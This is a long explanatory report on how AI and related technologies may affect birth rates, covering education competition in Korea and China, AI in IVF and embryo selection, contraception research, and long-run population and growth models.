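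The 28 per cent applies to couples in which the woman was born between 1970 and 1975. They had about 1.9 children each, so without the race they would have had about 2.4. The model leaves out marriage, which accounts for much of South Korea's low fertility today. Even if the same percentage applied now, it would raise the TFR only from 0.80 to 1.02. Families in the model also spend 11 per cent of their income per child, while real families spend 9.2 per cent, so the model may overstate the cost of the race. In its favour, couples in the model respond to cash payments about as much as real Korean couples did to baby bonuses.

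*The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026), a newer model of the Korean contest, lets families opt out of competing for places at elite institutions. It concludes that most private education spending buys a better position relative to other students, and that any payoff is hard to detect. Parents face the fees and the contest again with each additional child.

In *The Confucian Fertility Paradox*, Fang and Liu (2026) argue that the old imperial examinations rewarded having many sons, because each one improved the family's chance that at least one would pass, while modern systems that rank every student on one scale reward parents for concentrating their money on one or two children. They think this is why cash payments do little to raise birth rates in East Asia, since parents can spend the money on helping the children they already have compete.

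Evidence from other countries is weaker. Mahler and colleagues find that birth rates are lower in rich countries where parents worry more about education, and in American regions where competition for college places is stronger. These are correlations, and the places differ in many other ways.

### China's curbs on private tutoring

In July 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in academic subjects, restricted tutoring hours and limited homework. The government wanted to ease the burden on pupils and cut families' costs. The industry shrank at once. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* that it advertised over three million fewer jobs within four months.

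Researchers disagree about whether parents spent less. In *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed households and compared cities that enforced the rules more and less strictly, judging enforcement by official documents and news reports. Stricter enforcement increased the number of children with tutors, because parents replaced large classes with individual lessons. Families spent more money on tutoring and more time on schoolwork. The poorest quarter of families could not afford the lessons, and their children's results got worse even though the parents helped much more with homework.

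Pang, Xue and Xiao (2025), in *The Impact of the "Double Reduction" Policy on the Participation and Expenditure*, compared pilot cities with others and found the opposite on average, with both academic tutoring and spending on it falling. However, the fall came from families of low and middle social status, with no significant change among those of high status. In both studies, better-off parents kept buying tutoring, and the gap in tutoring between their children and poorer children widened.

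No study appears to have isolated the effect of the curbs on births. Births in China show no sign of a lasting increase. Caixin's *China Can Afford the Ultimate Stimulus* (2026) reports 7.92 million births in 2025, 1.62 million fewer than the year before. This drop is weak evidence about the curbs, because the pandemic and a shrinking number of young women also affected births. *Pronatalist Pivot* (Atkinson, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) concludes that China's measures to encourage births have not reversed the decline, but it does not test each policy separately.

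People's plans may have changed more than their behaviour. Lu, Wei and Fan (2026), in *Educational competition and reduced family size in China*, cite a study by Meng and others that used questionnaires and a randomised experiment and found that the curbs increased the number of children people intended to have. Zhou and Chen (2023), in *Will reducing the burden of extracurricular tutoring raise fertility willingness in China?*, used 2018 survey data to simulate a cut in tutoring and predicted that more people would want a second child. But if Liu and colleagues are right that tutoring costs rose, couples who planned larger families because they hoped schooling would be cheaper may since have changed their minds.

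Lu and colleagues' own study examined actual family size by matching the 2019 locations of about 186,000 tutoring centres to some 630,000 pupils in the fourth and eighth grades. Pupils whose school had at least one centre within 800 metres had on average 0.036 fewer younger siblings, or about 7 per cent, than similar pupils in the same county. With more than ten centres nearby, the gap was 0.058. The gap was largest among low-income families and not clearly different from zero among the richest.

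The pattern fits the idea that competition makes children unaffordable for poorer couples. But centres open where parents care most about education, and those parents may want small families anyway. Many of the younger siblings were born before 2019, so some centres may also have opened after the parents had decided whether to have another child.

### What Chinese families did when robots arrived

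The spread of industrial robots in China offers evidence of how parents respond when a technology threatens their jobs. *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2023) follows households in Chinese cities whose industries adopted robots to different extents. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot adoption lowered a person's chance of having a job by 6 percentage points and hourly pay by 9 per cent. The losses were mainly among low-skilled workers, men, and people in mid-career or older.

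Parents in these cities spent 10 per cent more on their children's education and sent them to more after-school classes. They had 1.2 per cent fewer children, or about 0.02 fewer for a couple who would otherwise have had two. Robots had no effect on marriage.

The formula predicts this result if robots raised d by making education look like the way out of factory work. Lower pay could also explain the smaller families, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The result also doesn't carry over directly to AI. Robots replaced workers with little schooling, so parents had good reason to think a degree would protect their children, but AI is spreading first in the office jobs that degrees lead to.

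### Liang's argument that AI will make children more expensive

James Liang, co-founder of the Chinese travel company Trip.com and a professor at Peking University, thinks AI will intensify competition between parents over their children's education. In *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (Caixin, 2026), he argues that AI removes entry-level work and requires skilled workers to keep investing in their abilities, so parents spend heavily on education to help their children compete. He also argues that AI makes careers and entertainment more rewarding, so people feel they give up more by raising a child.

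Liang also contributed to *How AI Is Squeezing Young People's Family Plans* (Caixin, 2025), a commentary on longer schooling that cites the weak market for junior staff and enrolment figures from two leading universities. In 2025, Nanjing University admitted 4,113 undergraduates and 9,222 graduate students, and Fudan University planned for 4,000 and 12,000. These figures show how common postgraduate study has become at leading Chinese universities, but they aren't evidence that AI caused it, and most Chinese students attend less selective institutions.

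Longer study would lower the TFR through the postponement effect. Suppose AI led a fifth of young people to study for two more years, so they had children two years later than they otherwise would. The average age at childbirth would rise by 0.4 years. If that happened over a decade, the TFR would be about 4 per cent lower during those years, a drop of 0.04 at China's rate of about 1.0.

The larger question is whether AI will raise d. Parents could spend more on a degree even if it pays less on average, because they respond to the gap between winning and losing. Suppose two children compete for one good job, and each child's chance of getting it equals their family's share of the total spent on tuition. If V is the difference in pay between the good job and the alternative, each family does best by spending V/4, the point at which another dollar of tuition raises the child's expected pay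 by a dollar.

- If the good job pays 100 and the other 60, V is 40 and each family spends 10.
- If AI cuts the good job to 90 and the other to 30, average pay falls from 80 to 60, but V rises to 60 and each family spends 15.
- If AI cuts only the good job, to 70, V falls to 10 and each family spends 2.5.

Liang's argument depends on something like the second case, in which AI leaves a few good jobs and makes the rest worse. ShanghaiTech University's note *AI 变革背景下的中国教育现代化* (2026) gives some support to the third. It reports that a high level of education no longer guarantees security, because the subjects that demand the highest exam scores follow rules that AI can learn, and that people whose work depends on emotional skill or complex hand-eye coordination are better placed. But it also warns that AI is replacing low-skilled work, which would hurt rural children with little schooling and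 keep the gap wide at the bottom.

Parents could also start competing in new subjects. Lei Xiaoyan, another professor at Peking University, argues in The East is Read's *Lei Xiaoyan* that schools must prepare children for an economy that rewards judgment, resilience and creativity as well as technical knowledge. If employers valued these qualities more, cramming for exams would matter less, but parents could pay for activities that develop them instead. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Chinese curbs increased tutoring in arts and sport as well as in academic subjects.

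Liang accepted in an interview that labour-saving AI could also raise births by giving young people more time and money for larger families (Gordon 2026, *China's birth rate just hit its lowest point since 1949*). He favours reducing exam pressure, which would directly weaken competition between parents.

### Could AI tutors end the race?

The main counterargument is that AI tutors could give every child the individual teaching that only better-off families can afford now. Poorer couples would gain most, because tuition takes the largest share of their income. They are also the couples most deterred from having children by competition in Kim and colleagues' model. An AI tutor might also have protected the poorest Chinese pupils, whose results fell when schools set less homework and their parents couldn't pay for lessons.

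The Korean curfews suggest that when rich families spend less on tutoring, poorer families follow their example. If AI tutors were good enough for rich parents to stop hiring human ones, competing over schooling could become cheaper for both groups.

An AI tutor would give no child an advantage if every child had one. Parents who care about rank would look for something other children lacked, such as a human teacher as well or a home near a better school. When the Chinese government closed large tutoring classes, parents competed by hiring individual tutors and spending more of their own time on schoolwork. In Kim and colleagues' main model, a tax on private education raises births, which implies that cheaper private education would lower them. In a second version, where parents compete for a fixed number of college places, the tax has little effect on births.

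Even on the optimistic view, births would probably rise only slightly. Suppose AI halved what Korean parents pay for education and they spent none of the savings on competing with other parents. A couple with two children would save about 9 per cent of their income. If parents responded as families elsewhere respond to cash payments, births would rise by roughly 0.5 to 4 per cent, which would add at most 0.03 to South Korea's total fertility rate.

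## Contraception, fertility treatment and AI in reproductive medicine

Jobs, schooling costs and entertainment affect how many children couples choose to have. Medicine also affects which choices are open to them, by letting people avoid a pregnancy or have one that would otherwise be impossible. AI is entering reproductive medicine mainly through fertility clinics, but the clearest evidence that reproductive technology changes family life comes from the contraceptive pill.

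### The pill and abortion

American regulators approved the pill in 1960. Married women took it up quickly, but in most states a single woman under 21 needed a parent's consent. States removed this barrier in different years, mostly around 1970, by lowering the age of legal adulthood or changing the rules on treating minors. Economists have used the different dates as a natural experiment.

In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued that the pill let young women start long professional courses without giving up sex or risking a pregnancy. They also argued that it made postponing marriage safer, because a woman who waited would find more unmarried men of her age if other women were waiting too. About half of American women graduates born in the 1940s married before they were 23, compared with roughly 30 per cent of those born in 1957. Goldin and Katz estimated that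 early access to the pill lowered this share by about 2 percentage points. Their estimate comes from comparing states, so it misses any effect that spread across state lines.

Martha Bailey's *More Power to the Pill* (2006) estimated that early access to the pill cut the chance of a first birth before 22 by 14 to 18 per cent. She found little change in the number of children women eventually had.

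Caitlin Myers challenged these findings in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017). A few states made abortion broadly legal around 1970, about three years before the Supreme Court legalized it nationally, and many states were changing their pill laws at the same time. Using a revised record of the laws, Myers found that access to the pill had almost no effect on early marriage or motherhood. Where young women could get a legal abortion, first births before 19 fell by about a third and marriages by about a fifth. The pill may have had little effect because it led more unmarried women to have sex, and some became pregnant anyway. The effects of the two reforms are hard to separate because they came so close together. But Myers's dates are more accurate than the earlier ones, so abortion probably mattered more than the pill for teenagers.

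Elizabeth Ananat, Jonathan Gruber and Phillip Levine (2007) found that much of the fall in births after abortion became legal was permanent, largely because more women remained childless.

### Fertility-tracking apps

AI has reached contraception mainly through apps. A user of Natural Cycles takes her temperature each morning, and the app uses the small rise after ovulation to predict which days she could conceive. When American regulators cleared it as a contraceptive in 2018, they reported that about 6.5 in 100 women became pregnant in a year of typical use, which is close to the rate for the pill. Such apps give people another option but don't much change how well they can avoid pregnancy.

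Couples can also use apps to conceive sooner. A 2023 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that timing sex with urine ovulation tests probably raises the chance of pregnancy from 18 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent over the few months the trials lasted. Many of those couples would still have conceived without the tests, but later. Adserà expects apps to mostly benefit people who are comfortable with technology and can pay for a subscription.

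### How IVF works and where AI enters

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins egg and sperm in a laboratory. A typical cycle has five steps:

1. The woman injects hormones for about ten days so that several eggs ripen instead of one. Doctors follow the eggs' growth with scans and choose the day for a final "trigger" injection.
2. About 36 hours later, a doctor collects the eggs with a needle.
3. Embryologists, the scientists who run the laboratory, mix the eggs with sperm or inject one sperm into each egg.
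4. The embryos grow for five or six days, and an embryologist chooses one for a doctor to place in the womb.
5. The laboratory freezes the other usable embryos for later attempts.

In the first step, software can suggest hormone doses and when to give the trigger. Hanassab and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to analyse data from 19,082 patients at eleven European clinics. They found that follicles (the sacs in which eggs grow) were most likely to yield mature eggs if they were about 13 to 18 millimetres on the trigger day. Patients with more follicles in this range also had more live births. The study used data from past treatment, so it can't show that following the software's advice would produce more babies.

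### Finding rare sperm

About one man in a hundred has azoospermia, meaning that a normal examination finds no sperm in his semen. Some of these men do produce a few sperm. Columbia University's STAR method (Sperm Track and Recovery) passes the semen through a narrow channel under a high-speed camera. AI searches the images for sperm, and the device diverts each one in a tiny amount of fluid so that an embryologist can use it.

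Columbia announced the first pregnancy from STAR in June 2025, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Why innovations in fertility care could further delay childbearing* (2026). The couple had been trying to conceive for almost two decades. The system took 2.5 million images in about two hours and found two usable sperm, which embryologists injected into two eggs.

This case shows that the method can work, but not how often. It could raise national birth rates only slightly. If 1 per cent of men could not otherwise become fathers and STAR gave each of them 1.5 children, the TFR would rise by about 0.015. The real increase would be much smaller, because surgeons can already retrieve sperm from some of these men and other couples use donor sperm.

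### Choosing an embryo

Embryologists often disagree about which embryo looks best. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each chose one embryo for each of 100 patients. They all agreed in only half of the cases. In tests on old records, AI trained on images of past embryos has matched or beaten individual embryologists.

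AI did not improve pregnancy rates in the largest randomised trial of AI embryo selection. Illingworth and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, assigned 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe to have their embryo chosen by an algorithm called iDAScore or by standard visual grading. Scans confirmed a pregnancy in 46.5 per cent of women with AI and 48.2 per cent without it. The plausible range for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse with AI to 4.3 points better, so the trial could not rule out a shortfall of more than 5 points, the limit the researchers had set in advance for accepting AI as no worse.

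The researchers wrote in The Conversation (2024) that the algorithm mostly chose the same embryo as the embryologist. Its clear advantage was speed. Dirican reports that it took about 21 seconds per embryo, compared with 208 for a person.

A trial called LOTUS had a better result. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* reports that 72.9 per cent of patients at seven American clinics became pregnant when AI helped to choose the embryo, compared with 68.0 per cent when it did not, which was enough to show that AI was no worse. LOTUS is probably the 440-patient trial that Femtech Insider says supported American approval of Alife Health's tool, Embryo Predict. If so, the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Neither trial shows that AI chooses better embryos than people do.

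Better embryo selection, by any method, adds babies only if women would otherwise stop treatment with embryos still in the freezer. Suppose a woman has two embryos, one with a 40 per cent chance of becoming a baby and the other with a 20 per cent chance. If she transfers one, and the other only when the first fails, her total chance of a baby is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52 per cent, whichever she transfers first. Starting with the better embryo cuts the average number of transfers from 1.8 to 1.6, which brings births forward and spares patients some failures.

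Starting with IVF can lead to earlier births without a lasting difference in live-birth rates. *IVF Beats IUI for Early Live Births in Unexplained Infertility* (Grossi, 2026) describes a New Zealand trial of 737 couples. Those who started with IVF had more live births within seven months than those who started with insemination, a simpler treatment that places sperm in the womb. Once both groups could have IVF, their live-birth rates were similar.

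### Robots in the laboratory

Machines can now do much of an embryologist's work on the day of egg collection, but they do it less well. Dirican describes a pilot with 11 patients in Guadalajara, Mexico, in which automated systems prepared the eggs and sperm and made the injections for 70 eggs, while embryologists handled 58 eggs from the same patients. The machines produced usable embryos from 27 per cent of their eggs, compared with 48 per cent for the embryologists. Twelve embryos from the automated group led to five live births. Conceivable Life Sciences, which makes the system, ran the pilot. Eight of the patients used donor eggs, which usually come from young women.

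Automation doesn't always save time. In a randomised trial, freezing fertilised eggs with a semi-automated system took 81 minutes, compared with 47 by hand, and 94 per cent of the eggs survived, compared with 96.7 per cent by hand. Doctors still collect eggs and transfer embryos manually, so a fully automated laboratory would remove only part of the cost of a cycle.

### Price and access

Cheaper treatment could add more births than better treatment, because many people who need IVF never get it. ESHRE's *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* (2026), a press release from a European professional society, reports that across 22 countries and regions, births from IVF and similar treatments were 2.67 times as common where patients' own costs were half as high relative to income. These treatments accounted for 11.8 per cent of births in South Korea, 11.7 per cent in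 Spain and 9.3 per cent in Japan, but 0.2 to 0.4 per cent in Brazil, India and South-East Asia.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of a price cut. People in South Korea, Spain and Japan have children late, which increases the need for treatment and gives governments more reason to subsidise it. The lead researcher, Stephanie Kuku, also works for Conceivable, which would benefit if people saw cheaper IVF as the way to increase births.

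Price isn't the only barrier to fertility treatment. Tierney and Greil (2026), in *Delayed childbearing and reproductive justice*, report that American women on low incomes and women of colour are more likely to be infertile but less likely to seek treatment. These gaps remain in states that require insurers to cover treatment. People are more likely to seek help if they know someone who has done so, and many Americans think of infertility as a problem of the white middle class.

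Lower laboratory costs may not reduce what patients pay. Dutch insurance covers three cycles, and clinics there can't charge for unproven extras, according to *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). In Britain, patients paid privately for about three-quarters of cycles in 2023. Prices there are unregulated, and some clinics charge extra for time-lapse imaging, which the regulator rates as having no effect on outcomes.

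### How many people can't conceive?

Two studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta suggest that impaired fecundity, the physical inability to conceive or to carry a pregnancy to a live birth, is a growing cause of low American birth rates. In *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used a national survey to estimate jointly whether a woman had a child, whether she wanted one (or another) and whether she had impaired fecundity. They found that, at the same age, impaired fecundity had become more common in every generation since the baby boomers. The desire for children fell sharply only in Generation Z, the youngest group. Hotchkiss and Partey report the same pattern and discuss microplastics among the possible causes.

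Women's reports of medical difficulty may also have risen because doctors diagnose more problems and people discuss them more openly. The trend depends on the measure. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the survey, the share of American women with impaired fecundity rose from about 8 per cent in 1982 to 13 per cent in 2015–19, partly because the later figure includes women aged 45 to 49. But infertility among married women, defined as a year of unprotected sex without a pregnancy, fell from 8.5 per cent in 1982 to 6 per cent in 2006–10 before rising again.

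Many women with impaired fecundity already have all the children they want. If a medical problem kept 5 per cent of women from having one more child, and better treatment succeeded for half of them, the total fertility rate would rise by 0.025 children per woman.

### How many births could better treatment add?

More than 100,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2024, from 449,772 treatment cycles, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). That is about 2.8 per cent of births. The British share was 3.2 per cent, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026). The table applies three changes to the American figures, using a total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.6.

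| Change | Extra births | Rise in TFR |
|---|---|---|
| Success per cycle rises by half | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| Patients' costs fall by a fifth | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| Patients' costs halve | 4.6% | 0.07 |

The last two rows assume that the relationship between cost and births in the ESHRE comparison is causal. All three are upper limits, because some of these couples would have conceived anyway or succeeded on a later attempt.

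Britain has already had a gain in success as large as the one in the first row. The birth rate per embryo transferred there rose from 20 per cent in 2014 to 30 per cent in 2024, while the TFR in England and Wales fell from about 1.8 to 1.4.

David Sable, a fertility doctor turned venture capitalist, thinks new technology could raise the number of IVF babies worldwide from 64,000 a month to more than a million, according to BioEdge (2025). A million a month would be about 9 per cent of all births, which would require the whole world to use IVF almost as much as Japan does now.

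Age is the main medical limit on fertility treatment. In Britain, 38 per cent of embryos transferred to patients aged 18 to 34 led to a birth, compared with 8 per cent at 43 to 44. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reports that in the United States in 2022, 43.1 per cent of planned egg collections led to a live birth among women under 35, compared with 3.2 per cent among those over 42. Most eggs from women in their forties have the wrong number of chromosomes. AI can help find a healthy embryo, but it can't create one if a patient has none.

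Women can avoid part of this decline by freezing eggs while they are young. About 5,580 patients did so in Britain in 2024, up from 700 in 2014. In the largest published group, at a Spanish-led network of clinics, only about 12 per cent of women who froze eggs by choice had returned to use them.

### Does better treatment encourage delay?

People who expect medicine to help them conceive later may delay trying for a child and end up with fewer children. The Institute for Family Studies makes a version of this argument about AI, and there is some evidence for it. Matilde Machado and Anna Sanz-de-Galdeano (2015) found that when American states required insurers to cover infertility treatment, women had their first child later but did not have more children by the end of their childbearing years. Naomi Gershoni and Corinne Low (2021) found that Israeli women married later and studied for longer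 after the government made IVF free in 1994.

Whether delay could cancel the benefit depends on how late people start trying for a baby. Henri Leridon (2004) calculated that 91 per cent of women who start trying at 30 conceive within four years without treatment and carry the pregnancy to birth. The figure is 84 per cent for women who start at 35 and 64 per cent for those who start at 40. He estimated that IVF makes up for about half of the births lost by waiting from 30 to 35, and for less than 30 per cent of those lost by waiting from 35 to 40.

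Suppose better treatment raises every woman's chance of having a child by 2 percentage points. Waiting from 30 to 35 lowers that chance by a net 3.5 points, so first births would fall overall only if more than half of women waited five years longer because of the new treatment, which is implausible. Waiting from 35 to 40 lowers it by at least 14 points, so a delay by one woman in seven would be enough to offset the gain. The calculation leaves out the fact that people who start later also have less time for a second child.

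The American result is therefore believable if the insurance rules mainly affected women who were already waiting until their late thirties. Better treatment is more likely to raise births if it reaches people in their twenties and early thirties who are trying to conceive now. Australia is a useful test because the state pays about two-thirds of the cost of unlimited cycles of fertility treatment and sets no age limit. Lazzari, Potančoková and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility*, expect the share of children conceived with this treatment to rise from about 2 per cent for women born in 1968 to nearly 6 per cent for those born in 1986. Some of that rise reflects births that women would once have had earlier without help.

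### Lab-made eggs and artificial wombs

Eggs made from other cells could remove the age limit on women's fertility, but nobody has yet made a human egg this way that could safely become a baby. Researchers have bred mice from such eggs. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made them discard about half of their chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the 82 resulting eggs grew into early embryos after fertilisation, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) describes how researchers turned human skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into early-stage sperm cells, which cannot yet fertilise an egg. In 2017, doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in artificial wombs, fluid-filled bags designed for babies born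 extremely early, not to replace pregnancy.

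## Population and economic growth over the long run

Remote work, cheaper fertility treatment and many of the other changes described so far would probably move the TFR by only a few hundredths of a child. In many countries the TFR is at least half a child below replacement, and a gap that large compounds with each generation.

### The arithmetic of decline

If replacement fertility is 2.1, a population with a total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.5 produces a new generation about 0.71 times the size of the last (1.5/2.1). After two generations the factor is about 0.51, or (1.5/2.1)². The table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming that mothers are 30 on average when they give birth.

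| TFR, if it lasts | Each generation relative to the last | Time for generations to halve in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 135 years |
| 1.6 | 0.76 | 76 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 62 years |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 37 years |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 22 years |

Total population responds more slowly than births, because the larger generations born earlier are still alive. A country might have 60 million old people, 80 million in the middle generation and 100 million young, or 240 million in all. If the young and each later generation have 1.5 children per woman, the next generation numbers 71 million. By then the original old people have died, and the total has risen to 80 + 100 + 71, or 251 million. It falls to 222 million a generation later and to 158 million the generation after that, when the old make up 45 per cent of the country, up from 25 per cent at the start.

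### Projections for this century

The world as a whole is near the beginning of that sequence. In the UN's central projection from 2024, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Populations on every continent except Africa and North America level off and then fall in the second half of the century. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues point out in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026) that the world has not had a sustained fall in population since the plague of the fourteenth century.

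Other projections are lower. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which expects schooling and contraception to cut African birth rates faster, projected in 2020 that world population would peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion by 2100. The UN's low variant, which assumes women have half a child fewer than in its central projection, gives about 7 billion people in 2100.

The UN has also lowered its population projections. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) applied the UN's method to its 2017 data and projected 11.3 billion people in 2100, about a billion more than the UN expects now.

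Much of the disagreement concerns what happens after a country's fertility has fallen. In the method that Collins and Page describe, the country's total fertility rate then fluctuates around a long-run average, which statisticians estimated from 21 countries that had already reached that stage. This pattern in past data doesn't identify anything that would push births back up.

Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would make the population decline faster and further than most people realise. Jones (2022) explains in *The End of Economic Growth?* that nobody should expect birth rates to rebound on their own, because two children is not a special number for a couple, even though an average slightly above or below two decides whether the population grows or vanishes. Weil (2024) makes a similar claim in the title of *Replacement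 Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*.

IIASA reports that, in data up to 2023, countries with a higher Human Development Index (a combined measure of income, schooling and life expectancy) tend to have lower fertility. This reverses the pattern in earlier data, in which fertility seemed to rise again in the most developed countries. Demographers had once hoped that development itself would restore higher birth rates.

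### Inherited fertility

Collins and Page propose that births could rise without any change in policy or income. Large families produce more of the next generation than small ones, so if children tend to resemble their parents in how many children they have, average family size should rise.

Suppose one woman has one child and another has three. The women have two children on average, but three of the four children grew up in a family of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. Collins and Page multiply this kind of gap by the heritability of fertility, meaning the share of the differences between people that genes account for:

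rise in TFR per generation = heritability × (family size of the average child − TFR)

One simulation uses a heritability of 0.3 for family size, the middle of the range that twin and family studies suggest. It also uses a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, to model family sizes. With that distribution, the average child comes from a family one larger than the total fertility rate (TFR), so the TFR rises by 0.3 in each generation. A country at 1.5 would be back at replacement in two generations. In the simulation, Europe's TFR reaches 2.46 by the end of the century instead of 1.83, and the world has 12.4 billion people in 2100.

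The result depends heavily on how much family sizes vary. If half of women had one child and half had two, children would come from families with 1.67 children on average, and the TFR would rise by only 0.05 per generation.

The heritability of family size also changes with circumstances. Among Danish twins, it was near zero before birth rates fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline, perhaps because family size had come to depend more on what people wanted. AI could again change which traits lead to large families.

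The record so far doesn't fit the prediction well. Fertility in Japan and Germany has been below replacement for about fifty years, long enough for it to rise by half a child per woman under these assumptions, but it remains far below replacement in both countries. Europe's TFR has fallen from about 1.6 to 1.4 since 2015. Selection may still be raising fertility while cultural change lowers it by more. One of the two researchers has since accepted, in a reply quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, that it is fair to question whether selection would lift fertility above replacement.

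### When high-fertility groups lose their children

Parents also pass on religion and customs, which children can abandon. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, divide a population into a group with many children and a group with few. If nobody joins the first group from outside, it grows only if

share of its children who stay × its TFR / 2.1 > 1

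Suppose a high-fertility group is 1 per cent of the population and has a TFR of 4.2, so it doubles each generation if no one leaves. The rest have a TFR of 1.5, so they shrink to 0.714 of their size each generation. The ratio of the first group to the rest grows by a factor of 2/0.714, or 2.8, each generation. It has to grow by a factor of 99 for the groups to be equal in size, which takes about four and a half generations, or 135 years.

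If only 70 per cent of the group's children stay, and those who leave have families as small as everyone else's, the group grows by a factor of 1.4 each generation instead of 2. The table shows the size of each generation, starting from 100 people in all.

| Generation | Group, if all stay | Rest | Group, if 70% stay | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 4 | 51 | 2 | 52 |
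| 4 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 29 |
| 6 | 64 | 13 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 | 256 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 | 29 | 29 |

If 70 per cent of children stay, the groups become equal in size after ten generations, or about 300 years. By then, generations are little more than half the original size. The sixth generation is the smallest, at 27. If fewer than half of the children stayed, their group would shrink.

Members of high-fertility groups would also need to keep having large families. Arenberg and colleagues examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. In all but two, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30. When the researchers split Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence, fertility fell in every group. In the United States, completed fertility was about 20 per cent lower for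 women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, among the religious and non-religious alike. The share of Americans who reported being religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

In the example, if the group's TFR fell from 4.2 to 3 and 70 per cent of its children still stayed, the group would only just keep its size.

In a more optimistic model by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their culture. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), groups with high fertility and high retention make up a growing share of the population until world population grows again, even if every country is below replacement for a time. The two models share the same logic but differ on whether these groups will keep having large families, which no model can settle.

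The Amish are the best-known case in which both conditions have held. According to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, their number in North America grew from about 180,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, or 3.3 per cent a year. Few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from births. If the Amish kept growing at that rate while the rest of the American population shrank at the rate implied by a TFR of 1.6 and no immigration, they would make up half of the country in about 160 years.

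Growth of that kind depends on how separate the community stays. *The Empathy Channel in Fertility* (Galiani and Sosa, 2026) links high Amish fertility to concentrated settlements and shared childcare, and notes that the Amish have access to modern contraception. Many Amish churches keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shed, and some let members use mobile phones for work. These differences could help test whether phones lower births or draw young people away, since any effect should appear earlier in church districts that accepted phones early. Those districts may also have fewer farmers, which a comparison would need to account for.

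AI could affect retention in either direction. Chatbots could lower it by answering questions that the community discourages teenagers from asking, while AI tutors could raise it by letting more parents teach their children at home. AI could also speed up the shift by lowering births in the majority. If the majority's TFR in the example were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the fully retained group would catch up in 3.7 generations instead of 4.5.

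### Fewer babies, less wish for babies

The decline in births could also reinforce itself. Galiani and Sosa suggest that seeing babies makes people want them, so each fall in births weakens the next generation's desire for children.

In *Baby fever*, Cavanaugh and Nelson-Coffey randomly assigned a total of 1,093 childless people aged 18 to 35 to look at pictures of parents with children or at other pictures. Happy pictures of parents and children increased the wish to have children, and in the one study with a follow-up, the effect was still present three days later. Pictures of children behaving badly didn't reduce the wish. The experiments don't show that anyone had a baby as a result. UBC's account of them, also titled *Baby fever* (2022), mentions the constant supply of pictures of families on social media.

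Galiani and Sosa did not measure the effect of seeing fewer babies. They built a model in which the strength of the feeling depends on E, the number of children around a person:

strength = 1 − e^(−E)

The first few children have the largest effect on the feeling, so it hardly changes while children are common and fades faster as they become rare. Its strength falls from 0.95 to 0.86 when E falls from 3 to 2, and then to 0.63 when E falls to 1.

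In the model, a rise in the cost of children that would cut births by 17.4 per cent on its own cuts them by 20.1 per cent when the feeling also weakens. That weakening accounts for 13.4 per cent of the total fall, though the share ranges from 3 to 33 per cent with other plausible values for the strength of the effect. Each round of feedback is much smaller than the last, so the total fall is only about 1.1 times the original.

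Pictures were enough to produce the effect in the experiments, so babies on screens may partly replace the ones people no longer see in the street. Software that chooses or generates images could therefore strengthen or weaken the wish for children, depending on how many babies it shows.

### Ideas and a shrinking population

Jones asks what a shrinking population would do to living standards. In his model people produce both goods and ideas, and ideas make everyone more productive because any number of people can use the same one. Let A be the stock of ideas and N the number of people. Then

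growth rate of A = a × N × A^(−b)

The constant a sets the pace, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Estimates from several industries put b at about 3.

The equation has a convenient consequence, which is that A^b rises each year by an amount proportional to N. If the population is constant, A^b rises by the same amount every year. Ideas then have no ceiling, although their growth slows. If the population falls by a fraction η each year, the yearly additions shrink too, and they add up to a fixed total. With ideas initially growing at a rate g, the final level is

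final A / A today = (1 + bg/η)^(1/b)

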